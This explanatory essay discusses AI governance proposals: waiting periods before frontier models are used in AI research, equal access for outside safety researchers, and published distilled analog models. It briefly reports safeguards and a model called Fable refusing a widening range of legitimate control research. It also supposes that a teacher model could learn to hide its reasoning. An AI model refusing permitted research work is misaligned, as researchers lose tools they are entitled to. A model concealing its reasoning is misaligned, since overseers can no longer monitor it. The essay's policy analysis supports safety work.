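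Anthropic has begun experimenting with a much shorter wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later models. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) proposes a variant in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any version was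 substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Without such a clause, a company could divide a big advance into steps too small to trigger a wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a far stricter rule, under which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

Mythos Preview shows how much these rules differ. This comparison assumes that its training ended when staff got it on 24 February 2026, and that Fable 5 counts as its public version.

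| Rule | Earliest use in AI research |
|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February |
| 10 days after filing with an auditor | 6 March |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton: once the public has the model | 9 June |
| Patel: after 90 days of public use | 7 September |
| Nine months after training | 24 November |

If the days when the export control order kept Fable offline were not counted, Patel's date would move to 26 September. By either date, Anthropic would already have had a better model. In practice, the company would have hurried to release something sooner, so these dates overstate the delay.

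### How much time a wait would buy

A wait does not stop research, because staff carry on with the previous model. A simple model shows the effect. Let $c$ be the ability of the best model a company has trained, and suppose that research goes faster in proportion to the ability of the model doing it. If the company has to wait for a time $w$ before using each improvement, then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = a\,c(t-w)$$

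where $a$ measures how much the models help. Growth is exponential, and its rate $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda = a\,e^{-\lambda w}$$

If AI ability would otherwise double every 12 months, a two-month wait lengthens the doubling time to 13.3 months, or by 11%. If it would otherwise double every two months, the same wait lengthens the doubling time to 3.1 months, or by 56%. A fixed wait therefore slows progress only a little at first, and much more once AI starts to improve itself very fast. This is presumably what Amodei means by calling the wait a "control rod". The percentages are only illustrations, because real companies release models in steps and also depend on chips and people.

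Two more detailed estimates support the same conclusion, but they aren't independent because both use the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because the wait applies to each new model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the delay to earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because other research would continue.

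Lifland supports the wait but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days, comparing the plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The critics are right that 14 days is short compared with the "extra year or two" Amodei had earlier hoped to gain. The experiment is still useful because it will show whether a company can separate AI research from its other work well enough to obey such a rule. For example, an engineer who uses the newest model to repair shared software may unintentionally help build the next one.

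### Equal access for outside safety researchers

A narrower proposal from the summer of 2026 would give outside safety researchers, evaluators and forecasters the same models that the companies' own staff use. It leaves out the general public, rival developers and governments. Its supporters expect AI to do much of the work of making AI safe, and they want people outside the leading company to have good tools for it. They identify five causes of a gap in access, starting with the one they expect to matter most:

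1. The company never releases its best models, or releases them only to partners such as the military.
2. It releases them, but months after its staff have started to use them.
3. The released version has safeguards that don't apply to staff.
4. The price is too high, or the limits on use are too low.
5. Staff can fine-tune the model for their own tasks, and outsiders can't.

Even a constant delay could become a large handicap. In one forecast the supporters cite, the best internal model in early 2029 makes software research 84 times faster. A model three months older makes it 9 times faster, and one six months older only 3.3 times. The forecast is speculative, and the supporters think it exaggerates the handicap, because much safety work is not programming. But the handicap grows in any forecast in which progress keeps accelerating.

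They expected safeguards to matter little, which looks too optimistic. Some researchers who study how to control untrustworthy models soon complained that safeguards against hacking blocked their work, and that Fable refused a wider range of it. Researchers who study AI development need something like the trusted access that vetted security workers already have.

Evaluators currently get much less access than employees. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) could use the model through an API for ten business days and see its reasoning. That is enough time to run some tests but not to use the model for a long research project. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For its autumn report on Anthropic's pace, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

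Companies reasonably object that every extra user is another possible leak, and that outsiders who can fine-tune a model or read its internal activations may learn commercial secrets. But if there are perhaps a fifth as many outsiders as employees who already have access, and the company vets them as carefully, the added risk should be modest. This proposal has the best balance of benefit and risk of those discussed here. It lets more people look for faults without giving strangers access to the model, and a company could adopt it now. It does little about concentrated power, though, because the company would still choose who got access unless a law set the criteria.

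### A duty to publish small distilled models

An October 2025 paper proposed a different compromise, which would require large AI companies to publish small *analog models* distilled from their largest models and trained in a similar way. Anyone could examine the small models while the large ones stayed private. The paper argues that this would cost little because the companies already have the data and equipment, and that safety methods developed on small models have worked on much larger ones.

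The experiments on distillation support part of this argument. A small student is useful for developing methods, such as a new probe or a way to make unlearning last, but testing it is a poor substitute for testing the teacher. NVIDIA's figures showed that a student can recover most of its teacher's lead in one skill and little in another, so an outsider who tested only the student would badly misjudge some of the teacher's abilities. Hidden traits may also fail to reach a small student. For example, if the teacher had learned to hide its reasoning, the student might show no sign of it.

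Releasing a student of a very strong teacher also carries a risk. The student could be good enough at hacking or biology to cause harm, and the company could not take back the released weights. Training a copy of the teacher to unlearn those skills before distilling it might help, but researchers have tested that only on small models.

Google does not name the teacher model used to train Gemma 3, so nobody outside the company can check whether a finding about Gemma 3 also holds for its teacher. A useful law would require companies to name the teacher and publish both models' results on the same safety tests, including the tests on which the two differ most.
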